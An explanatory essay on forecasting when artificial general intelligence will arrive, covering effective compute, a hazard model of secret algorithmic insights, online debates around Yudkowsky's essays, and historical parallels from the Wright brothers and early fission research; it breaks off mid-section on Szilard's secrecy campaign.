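# Forecasting AGI timelines when key algorithmic insights are unpublished

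## The forecasting problem and its basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when someone will first build it. Forecasters have good data on how many chips companies buy, how much money they spend, and how well their models do on tests. But AGI may depend on a better way of designing or training models that nobody has thought of yet, or that one company has worked out and keeps to itself. No dataset covers such an idea, so forecasters have to guess how much difference it will make, and when.

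Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, name this as a weakness of forecasts that rest on computing power. Better algorithms may matter more than better hardware, they write, and are difficult to forecast, especially when the techniques are unpublished and belong to private companies. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the authors checked and revised it.)

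### What a timeline says

A careful timeline is a probability distribution over dates. Forecasters usually draw it as a rising curve that gives, for each year, the probability that AGI has arrived by then. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. Few people have a whole curve in mind, so somebody has to construct it. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) works with a large survey in which each AI researcher gave only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a continuous distribution to each person's three points and then combines the distributions. Both steps take judgement, so the shape of a published curve depends partly on the analyst.

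Forecasters prefer the median to the mean because the answers are skewed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from the early 2010s that let respondents pick any year up to 5000. The median answer for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, while the mean was 2081. The mean was later because a few respondents named very distant years, and no one could offset them by naming a year in the past.

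A median alone doesn't show a forecast's spread. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085 for the full automation of coding, a milestone short of AGI. His median is five years after his 10% date but more than fifty years before his 90% date. His model had put the 90% date at 2062, and he moved it later based on his own judgement.

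Whether a forecast date is conditional also matters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports spring 2026 answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 at all. Someone who held exactly these figures would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, and their unconditional median would fall between 2050 and 2065.

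The institute also set a high bar, requiring AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A lower bar would presumably bring an earlier date. Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades, as a 2023 survey of AI researchers shows. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports their combined forecast as a 50% chance of human-level performance on all tasks by 2047, and on all occupations by 2116. The 69-year gap is surprising, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date partly by the time it takes to put a technology to use, but the survey's table gives the year in which each would be *feasible*, so that delay can't explain much of the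 gap.

Some forecasters instead predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Such a forecast has to account for adoption as well as invention. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. When key insights are unpublished, the most important date to forecast is when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that made it.

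### Compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual unit as the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The count covers the whole training run, not operations per second, so a slow computer running for a year can perform as many operations as a fast one running for a week. Because the numbers are enormous, forecasters talk in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

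Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats it as reaching either the same ability with less training compute or greater ability with the same compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the compute savings precisely. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. With f = 3, a result that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method takes 10²⁵ with the new one.

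"Algorithmic progress" is a loose term. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, includes better training data under the term and argues that data may account for most of the gain.

Effective compute joins the two quantities. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency that developers have gained since some base year. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article which the careers charity updated in October 2026, works with round figures: training compute grows about 4x a year, and better methods make each unit go about 3x further. Then

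4 × 3 = 12

and effective compute grows 12x a year. In orders of magnitude one adds instead of multiplying: log₁₀ 4 + log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 a year. If both rates held for five years, effective compute would grow about 250,000-fold, of which roughly 1,000-fold would be additional arithmetic and 240-fold better methods. An outsider has some hope of checking the thousand. The 240 is an inference from how models perform.

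The single multiplier is also a simplification, because f can depend on C. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage of 6.3x over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The same idea gave about four times the advantage when training runs were thirty times larger, so a reported 3x growth in efficiency over a year may partly come from developers running old ideas at a larger scale.

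### Three factors, one of them on a graph

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out what a date for AGI depends on. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a dialogue, partly with an imagined version of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had projected human-level AI for about 2010 from the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky replies that the date comes out of three factors. He describes them in words, but letters make the relation easier to see:

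- C(t) is the compute available at time t.
- K(t) is what people know at time t about cognition and algorithms.
- R(K) is the compute that someone with knowledge K would need in order to build AGI.

AGI becomes possible when the supply of compute, C(t), first reaches the requirement, R(K(t)). The requirement falls as knowledge accumulates, while the supply of compute rises, so the two eventually meet. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is safe to predict that AGI will arrive eventually but unsafe to name the year. Other forecasters dispute this conclusion.

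Researchers can measure only C(t) directly. K(t) has no agreed unit. They can count papers or measure how much less compute an old result needs today, but each method captures only part of the field's public knowledge. R(K) is even harder to measure. For abilities that models already have, researchers can look up how much compute training used. For AGI, they have no measured value at any level of knowledge, so every figure in the literature is an estimate by analogy or extrapolation.

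Effective compute is a way of living with this. Suppose that knowledge does nothing except make compute go further, so that the requirement at time t is R₀/E(t), where R₀ is the compute AGI would take with the methods of the base year and E(t) is the efficiency gained since. The condition for AGI, C(t) ≥ R₀/E(t), then becomes

C(t) × E(t) ≥ R₀

with effective compute on the left and a fixed target on the right. The forecaster extends one rising line until it meets one level one. This is convenient, and a good deal rides on the supposition. An idea that lets a model do something which the old methods could not do at any scale has no finite multiplier. If AGI needs such an idea, R₀ does not exist, and no amount of compute reaches it until someone has the idea.

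### How an insight can be missing

The simplest case is an undiscovered insight, an idea nobody has had yet. One candidate is a method that would let a model keep learning from experience after training, as a new employee does. 80,000 Hours lists the lack of this ability among the biggest weaknesses of current systems and cites the argument that AI cannot learn most jobs until a bigger breakthrough supplies it. It also allows that more training and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) might get far enough without a breakthrough. An undiscovered insight can move the true date in either direction. If AGI requires the insight, nobody can build AGI until someone finds it. The insight could instead be a shortcut, in which case finding it lowers the requirement and AGI comes sooner than the trend implied.

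A withheld insight is one that someone has had but not published. OpenAI trained o1, released in autumn 2024, by rewarding correct chains of reasoning, and the model scored about as well as people with PhDs on a hard science test. OpenAI did not publish the full recipe, and 80,000 Hours still uses the word "probably" when describing several of the steps. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek replicated many of the results and showed that a very simple version of the process works. Until then, K(t) was higher inside OpenAI than in the published research. Since it takes only one developer to build AGI, the best-informed developer's knowledge sets the date, and a forecaster who works from published papers will tend to predict too late a date.

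An insight can also be published without anyone recognizing its value. According to 80,000 Hours, AI had a reputation as a dead field in the early 2000s, although the ideas behind deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, dated from the 1970s and 1980s. Those ideas became powerful once researchers had enough data and computing power. In this case, the forecaster knows K but is wrong about R(K). The Transformer figures suggest how such a mistake can happen. A researcher who compared the two designs only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have undervalued the better one fourfold for the larger runs, and nothing in the results would have revealed the error.

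Outsiders can't tell an undiscovered insight from a withheld one because neither is in the literature, so "unknown insight" can fairly describe both. For example, nobody outside the AI companies can rule out that one of them has already solved the problem of learning on the job.

### Why forecasters count compute

Many timelines still rest on compute for practical reasons. Operations are countable, at least in principle, and an analyst can estimate them from the number of chips and the length of a training run. Training compute has also grown enough to give a long trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth for leading language models at 5x a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. According to 80,000 Hours, each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a steady gain in performance across many tests, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. *Agentic Large Language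 Models* explains that developers use this regularity to estimate how much better a larger model will be before they pay for the run.

Compute therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can observe, here nearness to AGI. The best-known forecast of this type, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors of 2020, based its estimate of the compute AGI would require on the human brain and on evolution. Compute is a weaker proxy than it looks, partly because, as Epoch AI admits, outsiders often don't know how much of it went into a given model. Yudkowsky compares the whole approach to looking for lost keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. The model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* does track compute, but in most of its runs the larger part of the progress towards AGI comes from software.

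How far this throws off a forecast date depends on how fast compute and algorithmic efficiency are growing. At a combined 12x a year, a forecaster who misjudges the requirement by a factor of ten is wrong by about eleven months, and one who misjudges it by a factor of a thousand is wrong by less than three years. But 80,000 Hours thinks that limits on chip production could cut the growth of compute to about 50% a year from around 2029. With efficiency still improving 3x a year, the thousandfold error would then shift the date by more than four and a half years. The shift would be larger if algorithmic progress slowed too, as 80,000 Hours expects, since researchers need compute for their experiments. If AGI requires a missing idea, more compute cannot replace it, so this calculation cannot give the delay. The evidence on timelines therefore has to show how wrong a date can be when K(t) and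 R(K) are only partly observable.

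## Theory: why unknown insights make the date hard to predict

Nobody can measure K(t) or R(K) for AGI, but we can still work out what sort of mistake a forecaster will make without them. Yudkowsky made the main argument in 2017 and again in 2021, concluding both times that most people will get almost no warning. Many of his critics agree that the timing is hard to predict, but disagree with him about how much a forecaster can still infer.

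### Peak knowledge and average knowledge

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* responds to people who plan to start worrying about AGI once it is clearly close. He thinks they will wait too long, partly because the date depends on what the best-informed developer knows, while everyone else estimates it from their own knowledge, which is closer to the field's average. If they can't see how anyone could build AGI, that mostly reflects what they know and is poor evidence about the date.

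Yudkowsky supports this with the examples of the inventors of the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor, who misjudged their own inventions a few years before building them, so an outsider can hardly expect to do better. Someone can honestly say "I don't see how to do this" fifty years before an invention or just two. To know that AGI was decades away, someone would have to know which insights were missing and how hard each was to find, and he doubts that anyone will know this until almost all of them have been found.

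Researchers also judge difficulty by the tools they currently have. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years pass before one computer science graduate can do in a week what the whole research community could once barely do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. This was an informal poll of strangers, so the number is rough, but the effect is plausible. People at the frontier work on whatever is hard, so their work will keep feeling hard however close the field is to AGI.

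At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists offered putting away the dishes without breaking them and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Scores were then between 50 and 60%, and a paper from around that time reached 70%. Yudkowsky argues that someone who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to rule out smaller things for two years. That doesn't quite follow, since one can know that a large project will take a long time without knowing which small part will be ready first. But the hesitation suggests that the panel's confidence didn't come from a worked-out model of progress.

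Yudkowsky expects signs of AGI, but he expects them to be like smoke, always open to argument, rather than like a fire alarm. He describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's success at Go more seriously because its methods were more general. Even so, he couldn't tell whether such a success comes ten years before AGI or much longer, since nobody has watched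 other civilisations build it.

Grace (2021) replies that a group can become much more correct without an alarm, a threshold or common knowledge. A few people who risk embarrassment by speaking early make it easier for others to follow. She would rather study how social pressure dampens responses to risk in general, a problem she thinks has workable remedies. Her reply is a good answer to the social half of Yudkowsky's argument, but it doesn't help an outsider learn what the best-informed laboratory knows.

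### How one unknown factor can spoil a date

In the 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that a forecast is invalid if any one of the three factors, C(t), K(t) or R(K), is unknown. He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, it would not give a date, because nobody knows what the minimum is today. Similarly, a forecaster with an excellent graph of computing power knows how fast the line rises but not the level it has to reach.

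The imaginary Moravec of the dialogue reasonably argues that if he has misjudged the requirement by three orders of magnitude, that is only ten years of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips. On this view, an unknown R(K) makes the date less precise but still possible to estimate.

The defence works for errors of that size, but Yudkowsky thinks they can be much larger. He suggests that in 1960, the known way to get AGI from an unlimited computer with the fewest operations might have been to rerun evolution, which would take about 10⁴³. Researchers now have gradient descent, which trains a network through a series of small corrections, and he estimates that this knowledge reduced the computation needed by ten orders of magnitude. At Moravec's rate, hardware would take about 33 years to improve that much.

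He also doubts that computation is the right unit for the comparison. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy differently. He expects them to use computation differently too. The analogy slightly understates the case for computation, because extra computation has steadily improved AI models and extra wattage has no such record. But it does show that a comparison with the brain can fail in a way that no margin of error would cover.

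### A hazard model

We can quantify the gap between insiders and outsiders with a simple model, though its numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose AGI needs one more insight, and each year there is a 5% chance that somebody finds it, however many years have passed. That 5% is the hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. The finder keeps the insight secret, has AGI exactly two years later and announces AGI that day.

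The average wait for the insight is 1/0.05 = 20 years. Until someone finds it, an insider who would know of the discovery at once therefore expects AGI to be always 22 years away. On the day of the discovery, the insider's estimate drops to 2 years.

An outsider who knows only that AGI has not arrived can infer only that nobody had the insight two years ago. At that point the expected wait for AGI was 22 years, so today it is 20 years. The same reasoning will give 20 years on any later date until AGI is announced.

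The outsider can also work out how likely it is that somebody already has the insight. This is the chance that a discovery happened in the last two years:

1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

or about 10%. The two results fit together. With 90.25% probability nobody has the insight and AGI is 22 years off. With 5% probability somebody found it a year ago and one year is left, and with 4.75% probability somebody has only just found it and two are left. The average is

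0.9025 × 22 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.0475 × 2 = 20.

The idea behind the model comes from a comment on the 2017 essay by a reader whom others address as Scott, then the head of the Agent Foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He imagines rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is 20 at the start, and it is still 20 just before the roll that ends the game. He can predict that his last forecast will be badly wrong, but he can't prevent it and doesn't consider that a problem.

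Another reader objected that people can learn about AI by studying it, which they can't do with a die. The same reader calculated that a 1 becomes more likely than not after 14 rolls. The median wait is therefore 14 rolls, so an outsider in the model who quoted medians would say every year that AGI was 14 years away.

In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky cites an old joke, which he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years from the day someone makes it. He takes this as a sign that forecasters pick a number that sounds reasonable. But if strong AI had a constant hazard of about 2.3% a year, the correct median forecast would always be thirty years away. The receding date therefore doesn't prove that the forecasters were biased, though it isn't evidence that they knew anything either.

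How likely it is that somebody already has the insight depends on how often such insights come and how long the finder can keep one quiet. The same formula gives:

| Chance of finding the insight each year | Secret for 1 year | Secret for 2 years | Secret for 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% |

The model's insider knows what every laboratory has, but a real employee knows about only one. Suppose four laboratories are equally likely to make the discovery, and an employee of one knows that it has not made it. For this employee, the chance that one of the other three has the insight is still about 7%, and the expected wait is about twenty and a half years, both close to the outsider's estimates.

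Forecasters can see AI breakthroughs happen, but Yudkowsky argues that after the next one nobody will know how many more AGI needs. The model can include this if public breakthroughs come at 20% a year and each has a one-in-four chance of being the last one needed. The last one then comes at 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% a year, as before, and a breakthrough that turns out not to be the last doesn't change the forecast. But if everyone knew that AGI needed exactly four breakthroughs, the expected wait for the last of them would start at 20 years and fall by five years each time one arrived. So forecasters can learn from visible progress if they have some idea of what is missing, and much of the disagreement about timelines is about whether anyone does.

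### Whether silence is evidence

In a comment on the 2017 essay, a reader called Sarah, who worked on applications of AI, accepted that a laboratory might secretly be far ahead of the published research. But she objected that this is always technically possible, so taking it too seriously could justify almost any fear. She wrote that seeing no sign of strong AI is at least weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

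*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the lack of a sign is weaker evidence against something when a sign was less likely to appear in the first place. Fossils form rarely, so a gap in the fossil record is very weak evidence that a creature never existed. If something would almost certainly have left a trace, the lack of one is much stronger evidence.

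The hazard model shows how much this matters. Start from the outsider's 10%. If a laboratory that had the insight would give itself away half the time, and nobody has seen anything, the figure falls to about 5%. If it would give itself away nine times in ten, the figure falls to about 1%. If it would do so only one time in ten, silence changes almost nothing and the figure stays near 9%. (This assumes that there are no false alarms.)

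Sarah thought a large secret lead would show. New papers from the top conferences disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, and she didn't think she would see that pattern if unpublished research were much more advanced, unless the secretive researchers were far more strategic than people usually are. This is a fair argument against a broad lead across the whole field, but a weaker one against a single withheld insight, because a laboratory can hold back one idea and still publish everything else. OpenAI's unpublished recipe for o1 is a small example. Laboratories have commercial reasons to hold back their most valuable ideas in particular, so the published papers are a biased sample.

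Some people also keep quiet about their insights because they are afraid of AGI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky uses mixture of experts, a way of building one model out of several smaller networks, as an example of an idea that might make AGI cheaper. He adds that he wouldn't draw attention to it if he thought it was really promising, because he doesn't want to bring AGI closer.

Another reader told Sarah that the argument about peak knowledge explains why no alarm will sound and was never a claim that people at Google already had AGI. Both can be right. A 10% chance that someone already has AGI, or 5% after allowing for silence, is large enough to plan for, but it is still much more likely that nobody has it yet.

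### Whether compute deserves first place

Carl Shulman made the most detailed case against Yudkowsky in the comments on the 2021 dialogue. He argues that AI progress depends on computing power, researchers' work and time. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour that goes into AI and its software has grown by only a few. Compute therefore probably accounts for most of the progress, and forecasters should give it the most weight. It also helps to produce ideas, because researchers with more compute can run more experiments and try methods that only pay off at a large scale. Nobody can graph K(t), but if he is right, it partly follows C(t), which can be graphed.

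Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant number of researchers doesn't mean constant knowledge, because the same people keep having ideas year after year. She asked whether extra compute could substitute for those ideas, and whether any amount of scaling could make Eliza, an early chatbot, competitive with the language model GPT-3.

A commenter in the same discussion reported experiments with old and new chess programs. According to the commenter, modern software would have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the compute that the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over a thousand. By that measure, hardware contributed more. But the commenter added that software looked far more important for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old programs basically could not reach it with any amount of extra compute.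 The results can therefore support either Shulman or Kosoy, depending on whether one measures progress by the 1995 or the 2015 level of play.

Mark Xu offered a way to reconcile them. He suggested that each algorithm improves with more compute over a certain range, beyond which the returns fall steeply. A new algorithm may do little better than the old one at small scales. Its main effect is to extend the range, so that performance can keep rising with compute as it did before. If researchers always find the next algorithm about when the old one stops improving, compute will predict performance well even though much of the progress depends on new ideas. Kosoy doubted that one smooth relation would hold across very different algorithms, and Xu's account doesn't guarantee that researchers will find the next one in time.

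Shulman's approach also gives a different hazard rate from the die. He starts from a fairly even spread of probability over how many orders of magnitude of inputs AGI will take. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the requirement lies somewhere in the next 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, each equally likely. At the 12-fold annual growth used earlier, developers cover 1.08 orders a year, so the chance of AGI in the first year is 1.08/12, or 9%. If five years pass without AGI, only 6.6 orders remain and the yearly chance rises to 16%. A year without AGI therefore shortens the expected wait, whereas an outsider watching the die learns nothing from such a year. If compute grows more slowly, the yearly chance falls, and Shulman expects it to fall if Moore's law ends. The calculation assumes that the requirement lies within the range.

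Adam Shimi replied to Shulman, cautioning that he was giving only his own reading of Yudkowsky. He agreed that compute is the next best evidence if nobody outside a few laboratories can know how to build AGI until about two years before it happens, but that evidence may still be weak. He thought Shulman had shown that compute matters but not how anyone turns it into AGI, which a forecaster needs to know to predict a date.

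Another commenter thought that anyone who says a forecasting method never works, as Yudkowsky did, should name an alternative and show that it would have done better. Yudkowsky's alternative is mainly to admit ignorance and adopt plans that need no more than two years' warning. That may be good advice for someone preparing for AGI, but a person deciding whether to begin a six-year degree still has to act on some probability distribution over when AGI will arrive, and a crude one based on compute may be more useful than none.

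### Which way the error runs

Being unsure which insights are missing doesn't by itself make the forecast date for AGI earlier or later, so it matters what kind of insight is missing. An unknown insight might seem to call for a later date because developers have one more thing to find. A foolish character in Yudkowsky's dialogue argues a version of this, saying that anyone unsure of their model should spread their forecast out and so move its median further into the future. Yudkowsky answers with the extreme case of a forecast spread so widely that its median is 50,000 years away. That forecast gives AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, which is a very confident claim.

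If current methods would reach AGI with enough compute, unknown insights can only bring the date forward, since developers have every reason to look for a route that needs less compute. A compute model then gives a soft upper bound, meaning that the true requirement is probably lower than the estimate. In the dialogue, defenders of Cotra's Biological Anchors claim that it provides at least this kind of bound.

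Yudkowsky replies that they are assuming the design they describe can produce human-level intelligence at all, which he thinks is probably false. His opponents then point out that saying their method might never work undermines his claim that their date was predictably too late. He partly concedes the point. He now holds that the method is very weak evidence about the date, and that he has separate reasons for thinking their date is too late.

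The case he has in mind, in which extra compute doesn't help, has a precedent. In 2007 the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the output of 107 models. Training one much larger model would have been simpler, but according to Yudkowsky nobody then had a standard way to get better results from far more compute. Wider networks gave little improvement and deeper ones didn't work. A forecaster who extrapolated the growth of compute from that year would have had no method to apply the extra compute to.

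In the comments, Kosoy and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, disagreed over whether today's methods are in that position. Kokotajlo thought that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and said that Cotra gave this a 50% chance. Kosoy found it plausible that only an astronomical amount would be enough, which would leave the figure with little meaning.

Suppose a compute model gives a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, assuming current methods will work. Suppose also that the insight from the earlier example exists, and that it leads to AGI two years after its discovery whether or not current methods work. AGI arrives by that route within ten years only if someone finds the insight within eight. Under the hazard model, the chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

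If current methods do work, AGI can come by either route. The chance that at least one of them succeeds within ten years is 1 − 0.50 × 0.66, or about 67%. If current methods don't work, only the insight is left, at 34%. A forecaster who gives current methods a probability q of working should therefore say

67q + 34(1 − q)

per cent. This comes to 50%, the compute model's own answer, when q is just under a half. Someone more optimistic about current methods should expect AGI sooner than the compute model does, and someone more pessimistic should expect it later. Near even odds the two errors roughly cancel and the median barely moves, but the forecast should be wider on both sides.

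### Two forecasts of a missing paradigm

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might work like the brain, described an extreme form of the shortcut in 2025, which he called "brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, AGI comes from a new paradigm, a different basic way of building AI, rather than from language models. The new paradigm needs little compute and gives little warning. Almost nothing that forecasters measure would reveal it, because the developer would need no giant data centre and the trend in language models' test scores wouldn't apply to a different kind of system. In the hazard model, this scenario combines a short secret period with a compute requirement that was met long ago.

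The brain makes it plausible that such a method exists. Yudkowsky is confident that someone who really understood the problem could build a mind as capable as a human one with fewer operations than the brain uses. But that concerns R(K) at a level of knowledge nobody has, and it doesn't indicate when anyone will reach that level. The hardest objection for Byrnes is that a large industry may reach AGI first by a wasteful method. Yudkowsky himself expects the first AGI to be far from the most efficient one possible. Shulman's remarks also count against Byrnes's claim about little compute. He observed that new algorithms tend to work poorly on old hardware, because much software research involves learning to exploit newly available scale. A team in a basement could run only small experiments, which might make the right idea look no better than the wrong ones. Chess is a partial exception, since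 one commenter noted that a modern program beats older ones on the same machine, except on machines too old to have the memory to load it.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, likewise said in 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system has to learn how the physical world behaves, and that text is a poor way to teach it. If he is right, q in the previous calculation is close to zero for language models, and forecasts that extrapolate their progress to AGI give too early a date unless another approach arrives in time.

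LeCun's claim could hold for the language models of 2026 but not for their successors, because developers keep changing how the models are designed and trained. In 2021 Yudkowsky guessed that the exact design of GPT-3, trained in the same way at a much larger scale, would level off at about the abilities he imagined GPT-4 would have. Developers changed the method before the guess could be tested. They added the training on chains of reasoning that produced o1, and the abilities of language models kept rising. A few more additions of that kind could supply what LeCun says is missing.

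Even if he is right about the path, the delay could be shorter than it seems to imply. Language models already write code and help with experiments, so they may speed up the search for whatever replaces them. In the hazard model, if they raised the yearly chance of finding the insight from 5% to 10%, an insider's expected wait would fall from 22 years to 12.

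## Historical record: aircraft and atomic bombs

A hazard model can show how secrecy would affect a forecast, but we need historical cases to learn how long inventors have kept secrets and how badly outsiders misjudged their work. People who argue about AGI often cite the aeroplane and the atomic bomb, partly because Yudkowsky used both to argue that AGI will come without a fire alarm. The original records mostly support the usual accounts but differ on some details that matter for forecasting.

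### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright took a new glider to Kill Devil Hills, North Carolina. It had more than 300 square feet of wing but produced less lift than their formula predicted. They suspected that the published numbers they had relied on were wrong, including the lift measurements of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer.

Wilbur Wright went home from the 1901 trials discouraged. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, which Aviation Quotations reproduces, he said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that men would fly one day but not within the brothers' lifetime. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so his two versions roughly agree. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. Both of Wilbur's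 accounts are recollections, however, and a speaker describing his own past error has some reason to exaggerate it. Octave Chanute, an outside engineer who watched the 1901 trials, was more optimistic than Wilbur and had assured the brothers that nobody had ever got better results.

The poor lift also showed the brothers what they were missing. Later that year they built a wind tunnel and measured lift for themselves. They flew a new glider in 1902 and a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903. Much of what they had lacked was accurate measurements, which two bicycle makers could collect in a few months, and nobody could have predicted this by counting engines or money.

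The Wrights shared their work at first. Within weeks of the gloomy remark, Wilbur described it to engineers in a Chicago lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901). They became secretive once they had designs worth protecting. By October 1905, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*, their third machine could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. They then stopped flying until 1908 because, as The Henry Ford's *The Wrights* explains, they feared that rivals would steal designs they had not yet patented. People began to doubt that they had flown at all.

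*Scientific American* declared the matter beyond doubt on 23 May 1908, after new flights at Kitty Hawk. The first detailed drawings appeared in a newspaper six days later, according to a chronology by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Some experts still remained skeptical. That August, as Wilbur prepared to fly at Le Mans, Archdeacon, a prominent member of the French Aero Club, was telling the people around him what was wrong with the machine's design, according to a biography of the brothers on Dayton History Books.

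By then a practical aeroplane had existed for nearly three years, and the first powered flight had taken place more than four and a half years earlier. The gap is longer than the two years of secrecy in the hazard model, even though the brothers' work wasn't completely secret. Outsiders had heard their claim but found it hard to believe.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from it as "moonshine". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* notes that he limited this judgment to the means and knowledge of the time. He was describing the problem at the then-current value of K(t), but people remembered his remark as a forecast.

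Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had a good idea of what knowledge was missing. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that from 1933 on, Szilard looked for an element whose nucleus would give off two particles when one struck it. Each could then strike another nucleus, and the reaction would spread. Leading British physicists thought his proposals unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that physicists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. If the splitting released enough neutrons, this was the process he had been looking for.

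Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, was sceptical that a chain reaction was possible. Participants in the AI debate often cite him as having been 90% confident that it was impossible. The figure comes from Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), published almost thirty years after the event. In Szilard's telling, the physicist Isidor Rabi passed Szilard's worries on to Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

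So Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10% chance of working, and the 90% comes from subtracting that from 100. This makes the story a weaker example of expert error, because a well-calibrated physicist who gives ten separate ideas a 10% chance each should expect one to succeed, and historians will write about that one. Fermi also made the estimate before anyone had measured the neutrons released by fission. By 24 February a news release quoted him saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible. By mid-March his group and Szilard's had found about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely achievable. The first reactor ran in December 1942.

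A bomb seemed much further off than a reactor. In the spring of 1939 Fermi, Niels Bohr and the French physicists working on fission all thought that nobody would build one for many years, if ever. Weart considers them entirely correct about the bomb they had in mind, a mass of many tons of natural uranium. A year later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain worked out that one could isolate enough uranium-235, the rare form that fissions easily, for an explosive mass. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton predicted that a reactor would produce another fissionable element, now called plutonium. Only a few people knew that the requirement, R(K), had dropped from a hopeless level to one a government could pay for.

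### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Since 1935, Szilard had wanted physicists to keep such results secret. In February 1939 he wrote to warn Frédéric Joliot, who led the French group, that a request for secrecy might follow. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to go along with a majority, and in March the Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers. Szilard's allies won support in Britain and from other American laboratories. They suggested that physicists still submit papers to journals, which would record who had been first but delay printing.

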